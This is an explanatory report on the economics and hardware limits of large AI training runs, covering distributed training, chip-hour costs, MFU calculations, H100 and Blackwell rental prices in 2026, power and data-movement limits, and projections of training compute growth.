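Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, from 2025, used this method to train QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines contributed, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. The system discarded groups of attempts that all had the same score, since they gave no information about which to prefer. Discarding them increased the share of work that distant machines could do.

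The traffic is small and goes mostly to the machines that generate attempts. At 16 bits each, the parameters of QwQ-32B take up 64 GB, which a machine with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about nine minutes. The machine sends back only about 40 kilobytes for a 10,000-token attempt, at four bytes per token.

The chips that update the model still need fast links, and each machine or group of machines that generates outputs must have enough memory for the whole model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, at a central site, so its experience does not yet show that scattered machines are better for large runs.

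### Can several sites replace one large one?

Epoch AI argues that developers can train a model across separate data centers, so a power shortage at any one location is unlikely to slow the growth of training much. Developers could build near existing power plants, and utilities would take less risk on several moderate customers than on a single enormous one. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that synchronous training at a single site was approaching its limits.

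Loss of quality is an objection to DiLoCo, but not to exchanging full gradients between sites in every step, which gives the same updates as ordinary training. For companies that can afford private fiber, the stronger objections concern engineering and construction. Long links add points of failure and complicate checkpoints and scheduling. Fiber that crosses state lines needs permits from many authorities. A future training method might also need more communication than distant sites can provide, while a single large site could run both that method and those that need less communication.

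Companies' plans reflect these disadvantages. Crusoe, a data center developer, designed a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming to be expandable to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects developers to secure the largest sites they can and to divide a run only when they must. It expects this mainly for runs that need more than 10 gigawatts, which would be divided among sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

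## How to work out what useful training costs

Peak FLOP/s per dollar is a good way to compare chips, but it leaves out most of the cost of training. A developer also needs servers, a network, a building and electricity, and the chips spend much of their time waiting or repeating lost work. The cost of a run is

cost = training compute × cost per chip-hour / (peak FLOP/s × 3,600 × MFU × effective training time).

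An owner calculates the cost per chip-hour from purchase prices and running costs, while a renter pays the market rate.

### From a chip's price to the cost of an hour

The next table estimates the hourly cost of owning an H100 that runs all the time and lasts five years.

| Item | Basis | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $26,000 over five years | $0.59 |
| Rest of the server | $14,600 over five years | $0.33 |
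| Network | $10,100 over five years | $0.23 |
| Interest on the hardware | 10% a year on half the price | $0.29 |
| Building and cooling equipment | $13,500 over 15 years, plus interest | $0.18 |
| Electricity | 1.5 kilowatts at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour | $0.12 |
| Total | | About $1.75 |

The server price of $40,555 per GPU is a median of sellers' asking prices for new Hopper servers, from Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a hardware price index. The highest asking price for a new H100 server is 1.7 times the lowest. The network is assumed to make up a fifth of the hardware cost, in line with the estimate that Bonato and colleagues cite. The building cost comes from Epoch AI's figure of $90 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $9 per watt. The interest rate and electricity price are assumptions.

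The chip itself accounts for only a third of the total cost. Electricity accounts for 7%, so cheap power saves little unless it also lets the developer build sooner. The estimate leaves out staff, repairs and storage.

The result depends heavily on how long the hardware stays useful. The total is $2.04 an hour with a four-year life and $1.55 with a six-year life. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) notes that financial analysts had criticized cloud companies for assuming six years. But by early 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts through 2028, which supports the longer estimates.

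### How to calculate MFU

MFU compares the speed at which a run does the arithmetic its model requires with the combined peak speed of its chips:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip).

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows the definition Google used for its PaLM model in 2022, which counts 6N + 12LHQT FLOP per token. N is the number of parameters, and the second term covers attention in a model with L layers and H attention heads of size Q, trained on texts of T tokens.

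MFU does not count recomputing activations as useful work, though the time it takes lowers MFU. Monitoring tools report "GPU utilization", a different measure. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that GPU utilization can stay high while MFU drops, because it counts a chip waiting for memory as busy.

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for readers to calculate its MFU. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for China, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in the number formats used here.

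1. The training compute was 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. The chips ran for 2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds.
3. Each chip therefore did 3.43 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.
4. Dividing by the 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ gives an MFU of 35%.

This calculation leaves out attention, so the true figure is somewhat higher. But DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in FP8, and the result is only 17% of the chip's FP8 peak.

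### Reported values

Karfakis and colleagues quote an MFU of about 38% for Llama 3.1 405B, but that figure applies only to the final phase of training, which used long texts.

| Run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% |
| ByteDance's MegaScale, 2024 | 12,288 GPUs | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, main phase, 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, long texts, 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 38% |
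| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 35% of the 16-bit peak, 17% of the FP8 peak |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | 32,000 GPUs | 39% of the 16-bit peak, 20% of the FP8 peak |
| Meta's failure-recovery test, 2026 | 98,304 H100s | About 46% of the 16-bit peak |
| Beam, 2026 | B300s | 21% in steady running, 18% on average |

The PaLM figure appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends aiming for more than 40%. The Behemoth figures come from the 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU that Meta reported for training in FP8. The figures for the failure-recovery test come from that test's 450 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the American company Reflection. The model has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token.

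MFU has probably risen slowly. Epoch AI found a 1.1-fold yearly rise in a small sample (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute.

### Why MFU figures are hard to compare

The choice of peak speed matters most. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the speed of 4-bit training by the GB200's 16-bit peak, 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. This fairly shows how much faster training has become, but not how busy the 4-bit circuits are. An MFU calculated this way could exceed 100%, since the chip's 4-bit peak is four times its 16-bit peak.

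Researchers also count attention differently. The model in that paper takes 57.9 billion FLOP per token, including 12.9 billion for attention. Suppose a run has an MFU of 40% by this formula, which counts all of the attention work. The same run would have an MFU of 36% if half of that work were counted, as *CWM* does, and 31% if none were.

Calculations of chip speed may exclude the time chips spend waiting. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, calculates the speed of TPUs using only the time they spend on the model's arithmetic. If chips compute for 70% of each step and reach 60% of their peak speed while computing, this method gives 60%, but averaging over the whole step gives 42%. Only the 42% figure is suitable for estimating cost.

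A higher MFU doesn't necessarily mean faster training, even when two companies calculate it the same way. MegaScale used GPUs of the A100's generation, which have a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At 55.2% MFU, each GPU did about 172 trillion useful operations per second. An H100 at 38% does 376 trillion, more than twice as many. Faster chips are harder to keep busy because memory and networks have improved less than arithmetic. Mixtures of experts such as Beam also tend to have lower MFU than models that use all their parameters, because their matrices are smaller and they exchange more data for each operation.

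A developer choosing between two systems can avoid most of these problems by briefly training the same model on both and comparing tokens per second per dollar. The two runs also have to reach a similar loss, because a faster number format may produce a worse model.

### What more chips do to speed per chip

Scaling efficiency is the speed per chip in a large system divided by the speed per chip in a smaller one. It depends on whether the job stays the same size or grows with the number of chips.

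Suppose 1,000 chips take 10 seconds to do the arithmetic for a batch, then spend 0.5 seconds exchanging gradients. With the same batch, 8,000 chips would finish the arithmetic in 1.25 seconds, but the exchange would still take about 0.5 seconds because each chip sends about as much data as before. The step shortens from 10.5 seconds to 1.75, so eight times as many chips make training six times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 75%.

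If the batch grows eightfold instead, each chip has as much work as before and the step still takes 10.5 seconds. Scaling efficiency is 100%, but this figure doesn't count the extra data a run needs once the batch exceeds the critical batch size. In the earlier example, ten times as many chips used 2.5 times as much compute.

When Meta doubled the number of GPUs training Llama 3.1 405B and kept the batch size the same, MFU fell from 43% to 41%, which gives a scaling efficiency of 95%.

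MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, also uses a fixed job, measuring how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. In the November 2025 round, Nvidia completed the Llama 3.1 405B test in 18.8 minutes with 2,560 Blackwell GPUs and in 10 minutes with 5,120. Doubling the chips made training 1.88 times as fast, an efficiency of 94%. Total chip time rose from about 800 GPU-hours to 850, so the faster run would cost about 6% more at the same hourly rent per GPU.

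Because MLPerf measures the time to reach a set quality, its results include the time spent on any extra data that a larger batch needs. They give little information about failures, since each test lasts minutes and covers only a small part of a full training run.

Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, found larger losses. They trained models with up to 70 billion parameters on up to 2,048 H100s, and speed per chip fell quickly as they added chips, even with well-chosen hardware and layouts. Fully sharded data parallelism became less efficient because exchanging data between chips took up more of the time. Other ways of dividing the model, which developers had considered less efficient, then became the better choice.

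A run can still be efficient on more than 2,048 chips if the model is large enough. Llama 3.1 405B was almost six times as large as the biggest model in that study, so its chips had more arithmetic to do between exchanges. The model in Meta's test on 98,304 GPUs was larger still, and its MFU was about 46%. Adding chips to a small job mostly shortens the run, at a rising cost.

### The cost of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

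An H100 running at 38% MFU does 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.38 × 3,600 = 1.35 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP in an hour. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes 370 million GPU-hours. At $2.74 an hour, a rent recorded for H100s in October 2026, the run costs about $1.0 billion.

The next table repeats the calculation for an advertised rent of $3.53 from the same month, and for an effective training time of 80%, which Meta estimated for a run on 98,000 GPUs. A renter still pays for the chips while they restart, so losing 20% of the time raises the cost by a quarter.

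| | $2.74 an hour | $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No lost time | $1.01 billion | $1.30 billion |
| 80% effective training time | $1.27 billion | $1.63 billion |

At the ownership cost of $1.75 an hour, the run costs $0.65 billion with no lost time and $0.81 billion at 80%. The whole chain from the bare chip to useful training looks like this:

| What a dollar buys | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, counting only the chip's price over five years | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ |
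| Peak arithmetic, counting all ownership costs | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Useful arithmetic at 38% MFU | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Useful arithmetic that the run keeps, at 80% effective training time | 6.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| The same on chips rented at $2.74 an hour | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ |

An owner gets about a tenth of the arithmetic that the chip's price and peak speed suggest, and a renter about a fifteenth.

A cost estimate can use either the steady MFU multiplied by the effective training time, or the average MFU over all elapsed time, which already includes interruptions. Beam's average MFU, for example, is 18%, which is 86% of its steady value of 21%. Multiplying the average by the effective training time as well is a common mistake that subtracts lost time twice and makes the run look too expensive.

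The calculation covers a single successful run, and a developer's total spending on a new model can be much higher. DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 was also a rental estimate, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and it excluded earlier research and experiments.

### Which rent to use

The two October rents come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower is an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The higher is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. EconoTimes does not say who published either figure.

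CF Benchmarks (2026), which publishes its own H100 index, notes that the market has no widely established reference price. Its index also covers neoclouds, but it tracks on-demand prices, so it may not be the source of the $2.74 figure.

SemiAnalysis, a research company, publishes two measures of H100 prices. One covers one-year contracts and uses a monthly survey of more than 100 providers and buyers. The other, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, combines prices from many types of provider and gives the most weight to the largest cloud companies. The ranges in the table run from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

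| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

The composite index hardly moved between October 2025 and March 2026, while the middle of the range for one-year contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35. Posted prices can stay flat during a shortage because providers usually leave their on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, so the first sign of strong demand is that no chips are available.

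Contract prices are the better guide for a large run, because a developer who needs 154,000 H100s for 100 days cannot rent them on demand. AI labs typically reserve large clusters for four or five years, often before the provider has built them. At the one-year rates, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost $0.63 billion in October 2025 and $0.87 billion in March 2026, not counting any lost time.

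### Rents in 2026

H100 rents rose by almost 40% in five months, although before late 2025 most of the industry had expected them to fall as Blackwell chips became available. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to growing use of AI agents and image and video generators, and to a sharp rise in memory prices. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some renewed their H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

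H100 rents were still fairly high in October. The index of completed rentals had fallen 1.8% in a week but risen 4.6% in 30 days. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) compares rents with the prices AI companies charge for tokens. Rents rose during 2026, while open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down. Companies that rented chips to run their models therefore paid more for computing and earned less per token.

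On November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of chips, which the Chinese news agency Cailian Press summarized in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips on multi-year contracts had dropped 30 to 40% within weeks. One cause was a new US export rule, which left more chips on the American market. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers also reduced demand.

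The other figures in the summary show smaller declines:

- On-demand rents for the B200 fell 8.8% from November 8 to 24, according to the rental platform Ornn.
- Featherless AI, a company that runs open models, signed contracts of three to five years for B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average rent.
- SpaceX cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, according to SemiAnalysis. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for large training clusters were still rising.

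On December 3, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some AI startups were renting more servers than they needed.

Together, these reports are good evidence that Blackwell rents fell in November, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The 30 to 40% figure covers only some chips and contracts. Musk's statement is about the clusters that matter most for large training runs, but his company rents them out and benefits if customers expect higher prices. None of the November figures covers the H100, so the $1.0 billion estimate still reflects mid-October prices and may now be too high.

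### Why rents can rise while chips improve

Rent depends on how much computing capacity is available and how much customers will pay for it. Better chips lower rents only after providers have installed enough of them to meet demand.

At Hashrate Index's asking prices, a dollar spent on a new B300 server buys 36% more FP8 arithmetic than a dollar spent on a new Hopper server. The B300 server costs $68,035 per GPU, 1.68 times as much as the Hopper server, but each GPU does 2.27 times as much FP8 arithmetic.

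If renters could always choose between old and new chips, an H100 would cost no more to rent per unit of computing than a newer chip. SemiAnalysis' composite index lists the B200 at $3.68 an hour and the H100 at $2.82. The B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100 in the same number format, so an H100 would have to rent for $1.62 an hour to be as good a deal. In a shortage, customers who cannot get a B200 have to bid for an H100, and its rent then depends on what the computing is worth to them.

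An older chip can also be the better deal. At SpaceX's reduced price of $10 to $12, a dollar buys about half to two thirds as much FP8 arithmetic on a Blackwell chip as on an H100 at $2.74. Blackwell is the better deal only for a run that can use FP4, and even then a dollar buys 4 to 25% more arithmetic than on the H100 if both chips have the same MFU. These are prices for small clusters, but they help explain why SemiAnalysis found that old H100s could still offer the best value for training.

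High rents make owning chips more attractive. At the costs in the first table, an H100 with its share of the server and network costs $50,700 to buy and about $0.30 an hour to house and power. Renting it out all the time at $2.74 an hour would recover the purchase price in 2.4 years, not counting interest. At $1.70 an hour, it would take 4.1 years. An owner who trains on the chips gives up this income, so in a tight market the cost of using them is closer to the rent than to $1.75 an hour.

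## How to project both trends

Training compute grows when developers spend more on each run or when a dollar buys more arithmetic. The two growth rates multiply:

growth in training compute = growth in spending per run × growth in performance per dollar.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, as Epoch AI estimates, spending on the largest runs must grow 5/1.49 = 3.4-fold a year. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold growth in training costs. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three quarters of the growth in compute. Spending rises with the length of a run as well as the number of chips, because developers pay for every chip-hour.

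The identity assumes that utilization and the chips' share of total cost stay constant. The growth rates also cover different periods, with compute starting in 2020 and price-performance in 2023.

The table shows what happens if either input slows. It starts from the estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Scenario | Spending per year | Performance per dollar per year | Compute per year | Largest run, September 2030 (FLOP) |
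|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 3.4× | 1.49× | 5.0× | 5.9 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips improve more slowly | 3.4× | 1.2× | 4.0× | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips stop improving | 3.4× | 1.0× | 3.4× | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Spending only doubles | 2.0× | 1.49× | 3.0× | 7.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Spending stops growing | 1.0× | 1.49× | 1.5× | 4.6 × 10²⁷ |

The largest run of 2030 would be about a fifth as large as the trend predicts if chips stopped improving, and less than a hundredth as large if spending stopped growing. But the spending trend is also harder to sustain. If an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, a run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size costs about $1.9 billion, and four more years of 3.4-fold annual growth would raise that to about $240 billion.

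### How much more a dollar could buy

Gains from shorter number formats are the closest to running out. Between 2016 and 2024, the shortest format that Nvidia's leading chip accelerated went from 16 bits to 4, which made the chip about four times as fast, or 19% faster each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that this can continue. A 4-bit format can represent at most 16 values, and a 2-bit format could represent only four.

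Developers can still gain from existing formats. Moving a run from FP8 to FP4 can make it up to twice as fast, but only once. If formats stopped getting shorter, the 49% growth rate would change little, because it counts bit-operations and so mostly excludes gains from shorter formats. Developers would, however, lose the extra speed they had been getting on top of that rate.

Transistors are a slower but steadier source of progress. Nvidia's dies have been close to the largest printable size since 2017, so each new generation needs denser transistors or more dies. The number of transistors per die rose from 80 billion in the H100 to 104 billion in the B200 and 168 billion in Rubin, or about 20% a year. If the cost of making a die had stayed the same, density alone would have improved performance per dollar at that rate. Adding dies raises speed and cost together, although Del Sozzo and colleagues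 note that smaller dies are less likely to have defects, so several can be cheaper than one large one.

The rest of the recent improvement came mainly from specialized circuits such as tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe such specialization as a way forward "at least temporarily". It was still producing gains in 2026, when Rubin's FP8 speed per transistor was 2.4 times the B200's. But as GPUs have become faster, they have generally also become more expensive and used more power, unlike ordinary processors in the best years of Moore's law. Price and power grew almost twice as fast for the fastest GPU of each year as for Nvidia's data-center range as a whole.

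### Memory, packaging and the price of Rubin

Supply shortages can hold back performance per dollar even when the technology improves. In 2025, the bottlenecks in AI chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins dies and memory stacks into one chip. Logic dies, which do the arithmetic, were not a bottleneck, according to a March 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

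Memory has since become more expensive. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports estimates from Bank of America's research division. The last row of the table shows the rack price divided by the number of GPUs.

| | Blackwell | Rubin | Rubin Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per rack | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| HBM per GPU | 192 GB | 288 GB | 576 GB |
| HBM price per GB | $11.26 | $18.40 | $18.49 |
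| HBM per rack | $156,000 | $382,000 | $1.5 million |
| Rack price | $3 million | $6 million | $21 million |
| Rack price per GPU | $42,000 | $83,000 | $146,000 |

HBM accounts for only about 8% of the $3 million difference between a Blackwell rack and a Rubin rack. A Rubin rack also contains faster network parts and 54 TB of ordinary memory, which these HBM figures leave out.

At these prices, a Rubin GPU costs twice as much as a Blackwell GPU. It is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 in FP8 and FP4, but only 1.6 times as fast in 16 bits. A dollar buys 1.75 times as much arithmetic in FP8 and FP4, and 20% less in 16 bits. Blackwell and Rubin came out about two years apart, so the gain in FP8 and FP4 is 32% a year, well below 49%. An analyst's estimate from July is weaker evidence than transaction prices, but it covers a generation of chips that came out after Epoch AI's data ended. Rubin Ultra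 will have to be more than 1.75 times as fast as Rubin to improve on Rubin's performance per dollar.

More supply could lower memory prices. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. In August, its memory commitments had already reached $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Orders this large give suppliers a reason to build factories, but they leave less memory for other chipmakers until those factories open.

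### Nvidia's margin

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and the company expects 71 to 72% in the next one. Customers would then pay about 3.5 times the production cost instead of 4. The margin is falling as costs rise, so the drop does not mean that chips are getting cheaper.

Nvidia plans to pass on some of these costs. In August, it blamed memory prices for the pressure on its margin and said price increases and new products would help bring the margin to 72 to 73% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, according to 钛媒体's Chinese news report *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for that year. On the November earnings call, Nvidia's managers were confident about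 pricing but did not rule out changing it in response to competition, according to 东方财富网's Chinese account, *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

Competition could therefore produce a large one-time gain. If Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to the 60% that Broadcom probably earns on Google's TPUs, prices would fall from 4 times production cost to 2.5 times. Performance per dollar would rise 1.6-fold, equal to 14 months of growth at 49% a year. But Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while it can sell everything it makes. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed the performance gap, but not by enough to threaten Nvidia's dominance.

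For planning, it is reasonable to assume that performance per dollar will grow 30 to 40% a year, since that range fits both the long-run record and the estimate for Rubin. If spending grows 3.4-fold a year, training compute would grow 4.4 to 4.7-fold a year.

### Money, power and construction

Spending on the largest runs has grown much faster than spending on AI chips as a whole. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow 75% in fiscal 2028, up from an earlier forecast of 70% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). According to Epoch AI, capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled in the three years after GPT-4's release, growing roughly 1.6-fold a year.

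The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of new computing power doubles every year. The share can keep doubling for a while because it is still small. A hundred thousand Blackwell GPUs cost about $3.7 billion, less than 1% of Nvidia's annual data-center revenue at the current rate. After four doublings, one run would use chips equal to about a seventh of a year's sales, and its developer would need additional chips to serve customers.

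Power is a tighter limit. Rubin does 1.7 times as much FP8 arithmetic per watt as the B200, an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year and runs stay the same length, their power use grows 5/1.3 = 3.8-fold a year. A run on 100,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each uses 150 megawatts. At that growth rate, the largest run would need about 2.2 gigawatts after two years and more than 8 gigawatts after three, whereas the largest data centers are now approaching 1 gigawatt. Longer runs and training across several sites would ease the problem.

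A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. In that time, fivefold yearly growth multiplies training compute by 29, so a developer has to plan a site for runs far larger than any that exist when construction begins. Sites for the runs of late 2028 must already be under way, so a forecaster can check projections up to that date against actual construction.

Colossus 2, the largest known site, has room for larger runs. If GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs were GB200s, they were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, a sixth of the site's 1.5 million. At fivefold yearly growth, a single run would fill the site in a little over a year.

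Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the capacity of the largest site will have grown 2.5-fold in 14 months, or about 2.2-fold a year. At 38% of the H100's 16-bit peak, all of Hyperion could perform 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. The fivefold trend passes that figure around April 2028. After that, unless someone builds a larger site, developers could keep up with the trend only by using shorter number formats, training for longer or combining sites.

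### The data-movement limit

Chips also become less efficient as a run spreads over more of them, because they do less arithmetic for each byte they move. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a best estimate of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for how large a three-month run on H100s can get before utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. That is about 20 times GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute.

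A simulator represented a language model as a stack of blocks, each with two weight matrices, and left out attention. It searched for the fastest way to divide the model and data among the chips. It assumed that no chips failed and that all experts received equal work, so the true limit could be lower.

The simulated developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended. Doubling the parameters therefore doubles the tokens and quadruples the compute. If the batch grows more slowly than the token count, a larger model needs more steps, and each step has to be shorter for the run to finish in three months. To shorten the steps, the developer has to cut the matrices into smaller pieces and spread them over more chips. Eventually the pieces are so small that the chips wait for data.

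When the weights have to come from high-bandwidth memory, the paper's formula for this limit implies

largest efficient run ∝ (n × W² × M / F²)²,

where n is the number of chips in a server, W the network bandwidth per chip between servers, M the memory bandwidth per chip and F its arithmetic speed. If chips become twice as fast and nothing else improves, the limit falls by a factor of 16. The estimate for the H100 is therefore slightly lower than the A100's 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, even though the H100 has faster links and memory.

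#### The latency wall

Developers can add bandwidth by buying more chips and links, but they cannot remove the delay in each operation that way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the resulting limit a "latency wall". They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny matrix multiplication on an A100 and allowed 9 microseconds in total, to include the network. The limit follows in four steps:

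1. A model with 100 blocks has 200 matrices, and each takes one turn in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. The 400 turns have to happen in sequence, so a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion steps.
3. With 4 million tokens per batch, those steps process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
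4. The 6ND rule gives a training compute of 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

A larger run could not finish in three months, however many chips it used. Delays begin to lower utilization at about a ninth of this compute, or 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

For efficient runs to grow much larger, delays need to shrink and connections between chips need to get faster. In the simulations, cutting all delays tenfold raised the H100's limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP. Connecting every chip at NVLink speed alone raised it to 4 × 10²⁹, and making both changes raised it to 5 × 10³¹.

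#### What has changed since 2024

The main calculation assumed servers with eight GPUs, but Blackwell racks have 72. Using a 72-GPU rack in the formula, with the B200's 16-bit speed and bandwidth, raises the bandwidth limit about 280-fold, to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Delays would then limit training before bandwidth did. This estimate is very rough because small errors in speed or bandwidth change it greatly, but it agrees with the paper's finding that much faster links between H100 servers would allow runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP.

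Batches have grown too, and both limits increase with the square of the batch size. Llama 3.1 405B's batch size of 16 million tokens would raise them 16-fold for a model of the same depth. Training on more tokens per parameter lowers them. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, and at that ratio the latency wall in the four-step calculation falls from 2.2 × 10³¹ to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

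The largest uncertainty is how quickly useful batches grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed they grow with the 1/6 power of training compute. With the power of 0.33 that DeepSeek had reported, the H100's limit rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The square-root rule for the critical batch size corresponds to a power of about 0.24, between the two.

Runs of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP should therefore be possible at good utilization on current racks. Developers will probably be limited by cost well before they reach the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices for H100s.

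### Chip roadmaps

Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in 2028. It reaffirmed these dates in November 2026. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company has supply agreements through the end of the decade. The largest cloud companies brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell.

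The racks may take longer than the chips. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, July 2026) described a rumored delay of Kyber, the 144-GPU rack for Rubin Ultra, from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, but Huang did not address the rumor. The rumor and Nvidia's statement could both be true if Nvidia first sells Rubin Ultra in a different rack. A delay would keep Nvidia's scale-up domains at 72 GPUs for longer.

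### How earlier forecasts turned out

Training compute did not keep growing tenfold a year, though OpenAI thought in 2018 that it could for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. Two years of tenfold growth would have raised the record 100-fold, but GPT-3 in 2020 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose about 4,700-fold in almost nine years, or 2.6-fold a year. AlphaGo Zero was an outlier, but even the growth since 2020, at fivefold a year, is only half the old rate.

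OpenAI was more successful at predicting that using more chips in parallel would drive growth and that cost would eventually limit it. It also argued that companies could afford many more chips because they used most of their computing power to run models rather than train them. A hundred thousand Blackwell GPUs cost at least 370 times as much as the hardware for the largest runs of 2018.

In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph forecast that training runs would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years, and that GPU utilization would begin to fall at that size. At fivefold growth from GPT-6 Astra, the largest run would reach 10²⁸ FLOP around March 2028, a few months later than they expected. Utilization is now less likely to fall at that size, because developers have racks with nine times as many GPUs as the servers assumed in the forecast.

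Extending the past trend has predicted performance per dollar fairly well. At the 33% yearly growth that Epoch AI measured for 2006 to 2021, performance per dollar would have risen 2.2-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. The measured rise was 2.5-fold, although that figure uses bit-operations instead of FP32 and weights chips by sales.

### Signs that a trend has broken

Performance per dollar rises when new generations of chips arrive, as it did with Blackwell, so one flat year is weak evidence that the trend has changed. A fair test covers a whole generation and compares chips using the same number format. If performance per dollar grows 30 to 40% a year, its average in the last quarter of 2027 should be 1.7 to 2 times its average in the last quarter of 2025. If the ratio is below 1.5 even though most buyers have switched to Rubin, progress has probably slowed.

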